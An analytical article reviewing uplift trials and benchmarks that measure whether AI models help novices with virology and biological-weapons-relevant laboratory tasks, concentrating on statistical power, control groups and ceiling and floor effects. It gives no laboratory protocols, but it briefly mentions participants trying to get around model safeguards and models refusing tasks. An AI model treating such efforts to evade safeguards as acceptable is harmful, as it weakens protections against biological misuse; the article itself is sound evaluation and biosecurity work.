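Refusals were a bigger obstacle in RAND's trial. Mouton and colleagues report that LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. One team said it had "defaulted to using Google instead". If people with a model work mostly as the control group does, the two groups' results will be close however capable the model is.

LLM B was more willing to answer, but its teams had the lower average score, so refusals can't easily explain their results. Those teams complained about having to check the model's claims and about getting useful material only in small pieces. The LLM B team in the first scenario said it had got the information it needed, yet its plan scored lowest among the twelve main teams, so users' satisfaction with a model was a poor guide to how much it had helped them.

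In OpenAI's trial, an automated search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. Some students also spent a lot of time trying to get around the safeguards. OpenAI saw signs of uplift and RAND didn't, which OpenAI suggests may be partly because its experts used an unrestricted model, its sample was larger, and its tasks and scoring were different.

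A trial of the standard product estimates how much that product helps users with its safeguards in place, so refusals belong in the result. It can't show how much the same model would help if someone removed the safeguards, and RAND did not test that.

### From "no significant difference" to "no uplift"

Some readers took the results as evidence that the models had no effect. One forum post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, though it acknowledged that the study could have missed small effects. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the additional risk negligible. RAND wrote in its abstract that the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Mouton and colleagues went further in their key findings, concluding that planning such an attack was beyond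 what the models could assist with, though they conceded that their results could not disprove the risk.

A non-significant result is compatible with no effect, but it may also be compatible with a worrying one, especially if the sample is small.

RAND compared eight teams that had access to a language model and the internet with four that had only the internet. The scores in the table give a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of model access. This is some evidence against a gain of one point or more, but the trial can't distinguish a moderate gain from no effect or a moderate drop in scores. A gain of 0.8 would have raised the average viability score by nearly a quarter, though the average plan would still have had multiple flaws.

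Mouton and colleagues state that their sample could detect a change of about 1.0 point, and that detecting a change of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. Given the published scores, 1.0 is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been significant, so a model that truly added one point would have had only about an even chance of producing a significant result.

The trial was also too small for how much the teams differed. The three teams that worked on the third scenario with LLM B scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24. Mouton and colleagues conclude that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had access to a model.

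OpenAI's trial was larger but still small. With 25 people in each group, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average). For the same chance of detection, the effect must be about 1.0 standard deviations when the level is corrected to 0.5%, and about 1.2 at 0.1%. The correction makes false alarms rarer but makes the test more likely to miss real effects.

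Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong statistical test. He reasoned that a Bonferroni correction makes sense when searching through many unrelated comparisons, but OpenAI had one obvious question in advance: whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, without adjusting for multiple comparisons.

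Marcus is right that the pooled test fits the main question better, but a test chosen after the results are known is less convincing than one chosen beforehand. Marcus himself calls for a larger trial of experts with a single preregistered test.

His other evidence is weaker. He points out that GPT-4 helped experts on all five tasks, which would happen by luck only one time in 32 if each task were a coin flip. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so if the control group happened to contain weaker biologists, it would tend to do worse on every one. The probability of getting this result by luck is therefore higher than one in 32.

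Marcus also highlights the experts who reached 8 out of 10 for accuracy, the level OpenAI had chosen as a cause for concern. On the formulation task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached it, compared with one of the 25 without. That is a risk ratio of 4, but it is based on only five people. If GPT-4 had no effect, at least four of those five would be in the assisted group about 17% of the time, and Marcus picked this task from among five tasks.

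Based on OpenAI's results, a modest uplift for experts using an unrestricted model is more likely than none, at least on written tasks. OpenAI similarly concluded that research-only GPT-4 may increase experts' ability to get information about biological threats. The evidence for students is weaker because their gain was small and the safeguards hindered them.

To support a claim of no meaningful uplift, a trial would have to specify the smallest uplift that matters and be large enough for its confidence interval to exclude anything bigger. OpenAI says it didn't know what size of effect would be dangerous. It also argues that standard statistical methods guard mainly against false positives, whereas in a safety test a false negative may do far more harm. Larger trials are hard to run, partly because they cost more and partly because they expose more people to sensitive information. OpenAI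 deliberately kept its sample small to limit that exposure.

RAND later published a less reassuring paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that newer models do raise the risk. They recommend benchmarks that better assess whether a model can guide a user through the key elements of success. The paper is an expert perspective on later models, not a repeat of the trial, so it doesn't show that the 2024 measurement was wrong.

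## Four groups on the same questions in the Scale AI and SecureBio study

Neither of the 2024 trials scored a model working alone, so neither could separate the model's knowledge from what its users got out of it. Zhang and colleagues gave questions from existing biology benchmarks to novices with AI models, to novices with only the internet, and to the models alone. The AI company Scale AI and SecureBio ran the study with researchers from Oxford and UC Berkeley. Some of the benchmarks also had an expert baseline, so a few tests have M, E, A and C on one scale, and real numbers can go into the identity.

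### Two cohorts and eight benchmarks

The study had 57 participants in two cohorts. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film or psychology, worked through written questions over two months. Each alternated between using AI models on one task and only the internet on the next, so the averages for the two conditions come from the same ten people. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition for a long computer-based task, and most did only one task.

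*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the study a randomised controlled trial, but that description fits only the 47 programmers. The other ten participants alternated between conditions by a fixed rule. Alternation alone is unlikely to have produced effects as large as the ones below, but ten people is a small sample, and every result on the written tests depends on it.

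| Benchmark | Cohort | Tasks | People per task | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Non-STEM | 60 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Non-STEM | 40 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Non-STEM | 40 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Non-STEM | 28 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| World-Class Biology | Non-STEM | 20 | 2 | 6 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Non-STEM | 18 | 1 | 4 hours |
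| ABC-Bench | STEM | 3 | 15 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | STEM | 1 | 15 | 13 hours |

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields. Long-Form Virology is a six-part design problem, which people attempted after preparing for up to two hours.

The control group could search the web and use other ordinary sources, but had to use Google's "Web" tab to avoid its AI summaries. The assisted group had a tool offering several models, including o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 was added about halfway through. Once an hour, people in this group could also have Gemini Deep Research search the web and write a report. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled about a third of all messages. A therefore reflects whatever mixture of models people chose, which is closer to real use than a trial of a single model but makes it harder to decide which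 M to compare it with.

Zhang and colleagues classed everyone as a novice based on self-reported background, though one control participant mentioned drawing on past laboratory work. Most people on the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. The researchers argue that this gave them little reason to cheat. It also gave them little reason to persist with hard questions, though this applied to both conditions.

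All four groups took the same tests, but the experts, who had at most half an hour per question and no AI, probably didn't answer the same selection of questions as the novices. The novices attempted 60 of the VCT's 322 questions. The study's expert score of 22.2% almost certainly comes from SecureBio's original virologists, who answered questions in their own specialties, because it is so close to SecureBio's original 22.1%.

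### Ten points over the experts, 31 points of uplift

The comparison is cleanest on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), where all four numbers, including the standalone models' average score, come from the study by Zhang and colleagues. The HPCT covers practical problems in working with human pathogens and, like the VCT, asks test-takers to select every correct answer. For the VCT, the best available substitute for M is o3's score of 43.8% on the original test, reported in *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

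| Score or comparison | HPCT | VCT |
|---|---|---|
| M, model alone | 41.1 (average model) | 43.8 (o3) |
| E, expert baseline | 31.0 | 22.2 |
| A, assisted novices | 41.3 | 27.7 |
| C, internet-only novices | 10.4 | 5.1 |
| M − E, margin over experts | 10.1 | 21.6 |
| A − C, uplift | 30.9 | 22.6 |
| M − A | −0.2 | 16.1 |
| E − C | 20.6 | 17.1 |
| M/E | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| A/C | 4.0 | 5.4 |

For the HPCT, the identity becomes

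$$10.1 = 30.9 + (-0.2) - 20.6$$

In a benchmark comparison, the average model scored 10 points above the experts, or 1.3 times their score. In an uplift trial comparison, the assisted novices scored 31 points above the internet-only novices, or 4.0 times the control score. Switching from an expert baseline to an internet-only control therefore tripled the apparent effect of AI on this test. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 20.6-point gap between the experts and the internet-only novices, because the assisted novices did as well as the average model.

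The VCT gives a different pattern:

$$21.6 = 22.6 + 16.1 - 17.1$$

In this study, o3's margin over the experts and the assisted novices' uplift over the internet-only novices are almost equal in points, but only by coincidence. The assisted novices fell 16.1 points short of o3, which is close to the experts' 17.1-point lead over the internet-only novices. The benchmark and trial results differ much more as ratios, since o3 scored twice as much as the experts while the assisted novices scored more than five times as much as the internet-only novices.

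The comparison also depends on which model stands in for M. o3 was the top model when the VCT came out, and Justen (2025) likewise found in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* that it was about twice as good as expert virologists on the text-only questions. But participants sent more of their messages to Gemini 2.5 Pro than to any other model, and Gemini scored 37.6% on the original test. With Gemini as M, the margin over experts falls to 15.4 points and M − A falls to 9.9. Uplift stays at 22.6 points because it doesn't depend on M. The trial's effect therefore looks about the same size as the benchmark's if the benchmark report features o3, and clearly larger if it features Gemini.

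### How much of the model's lead the novices kept

The four scores also allow a direct check on how well people used the models. M − C is a model's lead over internet-only novices, and A − C is the part of that lead that novices gained once they had access to models. Dividing one by the other gives the share they kept:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{A - C}{M - C}$$

On the HPCT, the share is 30.9/30.7, or about 100% of the average model's lead. On the VCT, it is 22.6/38.7, or 58% of o3's lead, and 70% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

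In their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found no significant gain from access to similar models. If that was because novices are very poor at getting useful answers from a chatbot, novices should have struggled on the VCT as well. They lost a fair amount of o3's lead there but kept more than half of it. The difference between answering questions and doing laboratory work is therefore a likelier explanation for most of the gap than poor use of the models.

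One weakness of this inference is that a written question is unusually easy to give to a model. In about 80% of the assisted cases that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the participant at some point asked a model for the answer, for instance by pasting in the question. Someone trying to work out why their cells died would have to describe the problem themselves. The study's novices skipped that step, so the share they kept is probably higher than it would be for problems without an expert-written question.

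It is hard to estimate current uplift from a newer benchmark score, because the share of the model's lead that novices keep may have changed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% on the VCT in June 2026, roughly 32 points above the experts. If novices still kept 58% of the model's lead over novices working without it, uplift would now be about 29 points. If they kept all of it, uplift would be about 49 points. Uplift could also be below 29 points if novices have become worse at judging answers that are further beyond their own knowledge.

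### Where the users lost the most

Novices did less well on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers basic laboratory techniques, troubleshooting and calculations. The best standalone model scored 49.2%, the experts 32.5% and the assisted novices 25.3%. The model beat the experts by 16.7 points, but the assisted novices scored 7.2 points below the experts and 23.9 points below the model. Novices still did better with models than without, but the uplift can't exceed 25.3 points because the control score can't be below zero.

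LAB-Bench shows a similar loss, with the best model at 63.3% and assisted novices at 42.2%.

Part of the contrast with the HPCT comes from the choice of M, which is the average model in the HPCT comparison and the best model in these two. Neither choice is obviously right, because the average includes models that a sensible user might avoid, and the best model is a fair comparison only if the user can tell which one it is. Many participants couldn't, and in about half of the assisted cases the participant expressed doubt about which model's answer to trust. One participant got contradictory answers from Claude and Gemini on a VCT question and had to search elsewhere to settle the matter.

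Zhang and colleagues suspect that the novices relied on the models too little. In about 83% of cases, people tried to verify what a model had told them, and greater deference to the models went with better scores. The explanation makes sense because if a model is right half the time and the person checking it would be right perhaps a tenth of the time unaided, many corrections will make the answer worse. But people probably defer more readily when several models give the same answer, and models are more likely to be right when they agree, which could also explain the correlation.

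The novices also had trouble judging their own answers. When assisted participants were 100% confident, they scored about 45% on average, compared with roughly 35% for equally confident controls. This overconfidence would matter more in a real project, where someone has to act on one answer before getting to the next problem, than in a test, where a wrong answer only loses a mark.

The result on Humanity's Last Exam appears to be the opposite. Assisted novices scored 27.8%, above both the average model at 10.7% and the best at 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that people add the most to a model's work on less structured, open-ended tasks. The evidence for that is thin. The novices had only 18 questions, so 27.8% would be five correct answers and 21.1% just under four, a lead of about one question over the best model. It is also unclear how open-ended the questions were, since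 the study lists the format as single-select in one place and short-answer in another, and one participant described weighing answer choices.

Some of this benchmark's questions were also online in full. A few participants came across them, and the researchers stopped collecting data on the benchmark early. Participants found a small number of LAB-Bench questions online too, and there the researchers asked people not to look at the answers and trusted them to comply. Finding answers online could have helped both groups of novices, so the effect on uplift is hard to guess. In M − A, it would probably favor the novices, because a person who finds an answer gains marks that a model answering from memory doesn't. On Humanity's Last Exam, one such question would be enough to account for the novices' lead.

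### Did the assisted novices beat the experts?

The study's most striking claim is that novices with models outperformed experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert baselines. OpenAI's trial made the same comparison, A − E, between students with GPT-4 and experts without it.

Assisted novices outscored the experts by 10.3 points on the HPCT and 5.5 points on the VCT, but scored 7.2 points lower on the molecular biology test. Even if two novices in each condition answered every question, all their answers were independent, and the expert averages were exact, the 95% margins of error on the novices' scores would be about 11 points for the HPCT, 8 for the VCT and 10 for the molecular biology test. Each gap is smaller than its margin, so the results are also compatible with assisted novices and experts being about equally good on all three tests.

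The uplift figures are much more reliable. Even if only one novice in each condition answered every question, the margins of error would be about 18 points for the HPCT and 13 for the VCT, well below the uplifts of 30.9 and 22.6. The true uncertainty is larger because ten people supplied all the answers, and answers from the same person tend to be similar.

Participants also knew which condition they were in. After each task, the researchers asked controls which obstacles they thought a language model might have helped them overcome, which probably lowered their motivation on the next task. Still, the controls got very little right. They scored 5.1% on the VCT, which is about three correct answers out of 60, or six out of 120, so uplift close to zero on these tests would be surprising.

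The other difficulty in comparing novices with experts is that the novices had three to six times as long per question. The extra time seems to have made little difference to the controls. Participants recorded a best guess every half hour, and the controls' scores hardly changed over a session. Their low scores therefore seem to reflect a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of time, and E − C would probably be similar under equal time limits.

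The assisted novices' scores rose during the session on most benchmarks, including the HPCT, so some of their lead over the experts probably comes from the extra hour. The half-hourly guesses would allow a fairer comparison between assisted novices after 30 minutes and experts after at most 30 minutes. On the HPCT, the 10-point lead would presumably be smaller in that comparison.

Novices and experts had closer to equal time on DNA fragment design, a computer task from ABC-Bench. STEM novices averaged 77.8% with models and 16.7% without them, an uplift of 61 points and the largest difference in the study. They had up to five hours, as did the twelve biologists in Liu and colleagues' own baseline, who averaged 33%. If the marking was the same, the novices with models scored about 45 points higher than the biologists.

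That is a much bigger lead than on any of the written tests. However, the task required a Python script, which seems to be why several biologists failed it, and the novices could program. Their lead shows that programmers with AI do well at a biological programming problem, but it is poor evidence that they match biologists at biology.

On another ABC-Bench task, about synthesis screening, both groups of novices scored zero, while Liu and colleagues' experts averaged 22%. A trial using only this task would have found no benefit from AI, because the task was too hard for novices with or without AI.

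### An odds ratio in the headline

Zhang and colleagues' headline figure is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than controls. This is the odds ratio discussed earlier, and it corresponds to a roughly 3.5-fold rise in the success rate. Its 95% interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87. With controls at about 5%, the ends of that interval correspond to success rates of about 12% and 27%, or 2.4 to 5.3 times the control rate. If the controls had scored 30%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would have meant a rise to 64%, just over double.

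Pooling all the tasks hides how much the effect varies. The assisted score was 5.4 times the control score on the VCT, 4.7 times on DNA fragment design and 4.0 times on the HPCT, but 0.9 times on Long-Form Virology. The study's introduction describes the fourfold rise on the HPCT as the most extreme case, although the VCT and the DNA fragment task both have higher ratios, and the DNA fragment task also has a much larger difference between the two scores.

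### When the control group has the key paper

Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight benchmarks on which novices did no better with models. The controls averaged 58.2% and the assisted group 53.4%, a 4.8-point difference that was not statistically significant. The type of participant can't explain this, because people from the same cohort did significantly better with models on two of the three ABC-Bench tasks.

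The researchers gave every participant the published paper that documents the method behind the task. Participants in an internet-only control group normally have to find the right source, recognise it and then understand it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper left participants to interpret it rather than search the literature, so a model had less to add. Scale Labs' *LLM Novice Uplift*, the company's summary of the study, also gives the supplied paper as the likely reason.

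Some evidence supports this. When the team tested models alone on the task without giving them the paper, the models consistently found and cited suitable literature. A model could therefore have found the source for a novice, and handing out the paper removed that advantage. One control participant remarked that a model seemed less necessary here than on tasks that depended on retrieving information.

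However, this benchmark had two other problems. The instructions for human participants left out a required section, which accounted for three of the ten marking criteria for the final part. When the team ran four models on the task without users, two of them refused most or all of the requests.

The missing instructions are unlikely to explain the lack of uplift, because both groups of people received the same incomplete version and the researchers marked them only on the remaining seven criteria. The omission does make the comparison between people and models unreliable, because the researchers marked the models on all ten.

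Refusals are a more serious alternative explanation. If the models wouldn't help with the task, the assisted group was in practice another internet-only group that had lost some time asking. But participants could rephrase a request or switch to another model, so a refusal was less of an obstacle for them than it is in an automated run. The study also reports that 89.6% of assisted participants gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards.

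That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from a language model's coding of people's written notes, so it includes anyone who didn't complain, and it covers all eight benchmarks. The published percentages also fit a total of 77 assisted cases, but the study had only 57 people, so the researchers probably counted people who worked on several benchmarks more than once. Refusals on Long-Form Virology could have been far more common than the overall figure implies.

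Still, refusals can only explain why the assisted group did no better, not why the controls did so well. Internet-only novices scored 5% on the VCT, 10% on the HPCT and 17% on DNA fragment design, but 58% here, and the paper is the obvious explanation. Some of the difference may come from the marking, since a long task with a list of criteria gives credit for partial answers and the VCT doesn't. Most likely, the paper raised the control score and refusals lowered the assisted score to an unknown extent.

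Chance may also have affected the results. The groups scored the same on the first of the six parts, the assisted group did significantly better on the fourth, and the controls did better on the second, third and fifth. If the paper's only effect had been to make the models redundant, the two groups should have scored about the same on every part. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points and each group had 15 people, the 95% confidence interval for uplift would run from about −19 to +10 points, so a modest benefit from the models would still be possible.

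The assisted group beat the average model on this task, but that average counts refusals as zero, so M here reflects the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge. If two of the four models scored nothing, the other two must have averaged about twice the overall figure.

C depends heavily on what the researchers give the control group. SecureBio lowered it on the VCT by discarding questions that a web search could answer, and giving the control group the key paper probably raised it on Long-Form Virology. A control group without the paper represents a beginner starting from nothing, while one with the paper represents someone who has already found the right source. The second case is plausible, since OpenAI found that dangerous material was easier to locate online than it had expected. Testing novices with and without the paper, and with and without models, would show how much of a model's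 help consists of finding the source. Zhang's team compared novices with and without models, but gave all of them the paper.

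## The Active Site laboratory trial

In the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, participants had a list of goals, a stocked laboratory and eight weeks. The researchers mostly marked what participants made rather than what they wrote. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' novices, the participants had no written question that they could paste into a model to get an answer to copy out.

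The nonprofit Active Site, formerly Panoplia Laboratories, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so many already knew some biology.

Participants worked through 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) and could not study the tasks at home. The five tasks were micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the core sequence, a stand-in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and the team chose unrelated materials for the tasks so that combining them would not produce anything dangerous. Participants received safety training but no protocols, and could try each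 task as often as they liked.

The 77 people in the assisted group could use the internet and any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. For most of the trial, these were o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges, so refusals probably mattered less than in the 2024 trials. All participants took a four-hour course on using AI before being randomly assigned to groups.

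The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Participants knew their own group, which might have discouraged the controls, but the attendance records show little sign of that. Twelve controls and 13 assisted participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counts any task they had not completed as a failure.

### The internet without AI or people

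The 76 controls could search the web, watch videos and read discussion forums, but not post on them. Filters on the study laptops and the network blocked every AI tool the team knew of, including search engines' AI summaries.

The blocking seems to have worked. In an exit survey, 65 controls said they had never used AI during the study, two said they had used it once, and two said they had used it in up to a quarter of their sessions. The other seven gave no data. Leaving out the four who admitted using AI did not change any conclusion. Even if those seven had also used it, and all 11 had benefited as much as the assisted group, the measured effect would have been only about a seventh smaller than the true one.

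*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the rules were unrealistic because someone planning harm could ask questions on Reddit or email a professor with a cover story. It proposes giving both groups every realistic tool and withholding only the models from the controls.

That would better match the real alternative to AI. But the ban on human help probably didn't hide a large benefit from AI. Helpful strangers would probably have raised the control group's success rate, and they might have given the assisted group some of the advice it got from models. The ban therefore probably made it easier for AI to show an advantage, except on tasks so hard that nearly everyone failed.

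The controls also had access to YouTube, which participants in both groups named as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The assisted group made fewer web searches than the controls but still watched a lot of video. The laboratory tasks had no equivalent of the VCT's web-search filter, so the controls could use anything they learned from videos.

### What the two groups completed

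The preregistered main outcome was completing the whole core sequence, which four assisted participants and five controls did. The last column of the table shows what the risk ratio would have been if everyone in the assisted group had succeeded.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 1.3 |
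| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 1.8 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 5.4 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 8.4 |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 15.2 |
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 15.2 |

The assisted group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (one-sided p = 0.059). The team lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial because of limits on the materials it had supplied, but did so before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group.

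Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted one statistical model to all five tasks. The model uses data from the other tasks to inform each task's estimate, and it accounts for differences in participants' skill. The estimated risk ratio for a typical task of this kind is 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

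The team chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less trust than the registered one. But it uses far more of the trial's data than the count of nine people who completed the core sequence, and a modest benefit summarizes the whole trial better than the 0.79. *From Protocol to Pipette* incorrectly describes the pooled 1.4-fold improvement as faster progress through the steps, when it refers to completing a task.

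### The ceiling in cell culture

A success rate can't exceed 100%, so the risk ratio can't exceed one divided by the control group's rate:

$$\frac{A}{C} \le \frac{1}{C}$$

In cell culture, C was 0.553, so the maximum ratio was about 1.8. Even if the models had been perfect and everyone had used them perfectly, the trial couldn't have shown a doubling. This is a ceiling effect, in which the controls do so well that there is little room for improvement.

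The gain of 13.6 percentage points looks larger relative to the maximum possible gain. The failure rate was 44.7% without access to AI and 31.2% with it, a reduction of about 30%. The odds ratio, which has no upper limit, was 1.79, the highest of the five tasks. Virus production and RNA quantification both had odds ratios of about 1.65, although their risk ratios were higher than this task's.

The difference in speed, which isn't subject to the same ceiling, was significant. Over the course of the study, the assisted group succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, and with fewer attempts. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the assisted group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of controls, and this difference was also significant. This comparison is weaker evidence because attendance happens after random assignment, so the people who kept coming may differ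 between the groups.

Hong and colleagues write that the controls did much better at cell culture than anticipated. More than half of these novices learned to keep cells alive from the internet, without a teacher or AI, even though the task is supposed to depend on tacit knowledge, which people normally pick up by working beside someone experienced. But when the team calculated how many participants it needed, it had assumed a 53% success rate for controls, and the actual rate was almost exactly that. So the result contradicts a common belief about the task more than it contradicts the team's own planning.

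*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot by Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), ran into a similar ceiling. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished all the stages, compared with one of the five controls, a risk ratio of 3. After those who failed tried again, four people with o1 and three controls had finished, and the ratio fell to 1.3. A chemical test then confirmed the protein in samples from three people in the o1 group and two in the control group. With so few people, even the first-attempt result is weak evidence. If o1 made no difference, a split at least that favourable to it would still occur about a quarter of the time.

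Staff also helped participants who were stuck, which probably raised the control group's score. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore caution against drawing strong conclusions from the controls' performance. They recommend that later studies use a task that few or no controls can complete, because a study can miss real uplift if most controls succeed.

### The floor in the core sequence

By that standard, the core sequence in the Active Site trial was an excellent choice, since more than 93% of controls failed it, but almost all of the assisted group failed it too. Success rates this close to zero in both groups create a floor effect. The ratio of assisted to control success rates could in principle reach 15, but a moderate improvement would mean only a few more people succeeding.

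With five completions in the control group, the assisted group would have needed 13, or 17% of its members, for a significant result. That is about 2.6 times the control rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the control group's observed success rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. The non-significant result is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect but almost none against a doubling.

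The ratio of 0.79 is also fragile. Two more completions in the assisted group would have raised it to 1.18.

The counts for the separate tasks help explain how the assisted group could do better on most of them but worse overall. Nine controls succeeded at virus production, and five of them also completed the other two core tasks. In the assisted group, 14 people succeeded at virus production, but only four of them also completed the other two, and cloning stopped most of the 14. The numbers are too small to tell whether AI made cloning harder or the assisted group was unlucky.

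### Progress short of success

Pass-or-fail results don't show how far people got before they failed. Hong and colleagues therefore divided every task except micropipetting into steps and recorded the last step each participant reached. For 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the assisted group than of the control group reached the step. The exception was the final step of cloning. Active Site's own summary puts the count at 16 of 17 steps.

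This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are not 22 independent tests. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a small group of strong participants can produce a lead at every step. A model that treats each person's furthest step as a single result avoids this problem. It gives an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

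Some of the early steps also measure activity more than skill. Starting a task counts as a step, and so does requesting materials, even the wrong ones. In the cloning task, the assisted group made its first requests sooner than the controls but requested the correct materials at a similar rate.

The team had also registered a partial goal for each task in advance, and these goals avoid some of that weakness. The assisted group reached the partial goal more often in cell culture (75.3% versus 64.5%), cloning (28.6% versus 23.7%) and RNA quantification (18.2% versus 9.2%), while about 13% of each group reached it in virus production. None of these differences is statistically significant either, but a small real benefit would produce a similar pattern.

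### What forecasters expected

While the trial was running, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict its outcome. The median forecast was that 12% of controls and 27% of the assisted group would complete the core sequence, according to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues.

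| Prediction or result | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.25 | 15 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 8 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 | 21.6 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 |

The forecast for the assisted group was about 5.2 times too high. That error has two parts, since the predicted success rate with AI is the predicted control rate multiplied by the predicted effect:

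$$\frac{27}{5.2} = \frac{12}{6.6} \times \frac{2.25}{0.79} \approx 1.82 \times 2.85$$

The forecasters overestimated how well novices would do without AI by a factor of about 1.8, and the effect of AI by a factor of about 2.8. The first error was about how hard laboratory work is, not about AI. The second depends on the uncertain estimate of 0.79. With the pooled estimate of 1.32 instead, the second error would be a factor of 1.7, about the same as the first.

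The trial also doesn't show that the forecasters were wrong about the effect. Their ratio of 2.25 is within the trial's 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, though near its upper end. At that ratio, the control group's actual rate would have implied about 11 completions in the assisted group, too few for a statistically significant difference.

The forecasters expected a gain of 15 percentage points, which is above the trial's interval for the difference, −9.9 to +6.9 points. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with the predicted gain in points, but they are compatible with the predicted ratio, because the controls did so poorly that even a doubling would have added fewer than seven points.

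The two errors need separating because somebody can know little about how beginners fare in a laboratory and still have a sensible view of how much a chatbot would help them. The virologists made the worst predictions of the success rates, expecting more than four times as many controls to finish as did. Yet their two medians imply an effect of about 1.3, close to the pooled estimate. This may be luck, since there were only 17 virologists and a ratio of medians isn't the same as a typical person's predicted ratio. Parry and colleagues report that the superforecasters were closest on the success rates, but warn that the comparison between groups is noisy.

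Hong and colleagues' planning assumptions can also be compared with the results for each task. For cell culture, they had assumed that AI would raise success from 53% to 58%, and the observed gain was more than twice that. For virus production, they had assumed that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.5 and found almost exactly that ratio, although both groups succeeded far less often than planned. For cloning, they had assumed a rise from 58.5% to 85.5%, but both groups ended up below 20%, with the assisted group slightly behind.

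Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters saw the results and answered again. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Only 26 people lowered their estimate, while 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. That seems reasonable, since the trial corrected a widespread guess about novices but measured the effect of AI only roughly.

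### Why the effect was smaller than the benchmarks suggested

If experts outperform novices, the identity implies that the effect of AI should look larger against a novice control than against an expert baseline. Trained molecular biologists would surely have completed the core sequence more than 6.6% of the time, so the choice of control group can't explain the small effect.

Nobody can complete the calculation without E or M for these tasks. The closest thing to an expert reference is the revised pass mark for virus production, which the team set to match what its own staff could achieve. This leaves two broad explanations. The novices may have failed to use information the models had, or the models may have lacked information the tasks required.

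Hong and colleagues give some weight to the first. Two-fifths of the assisted group never uploaded an image to a model, though a photograph is an obvious way to ask about a cell culture. Usage ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), but heavier users did not do significantly better at cell culture. The team takes this as evidence against a simple rule that more AI use means more success.

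That is weak evidence for or against a benefit from heavy use. People who are stuck ask more questions, which would hide a benefit, and the estimate is imprecise (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73). Scores on a non-verbal reasoning test predicted success at cell culture much better than heavy use did, while earlier experience in biology did not predict it at all.

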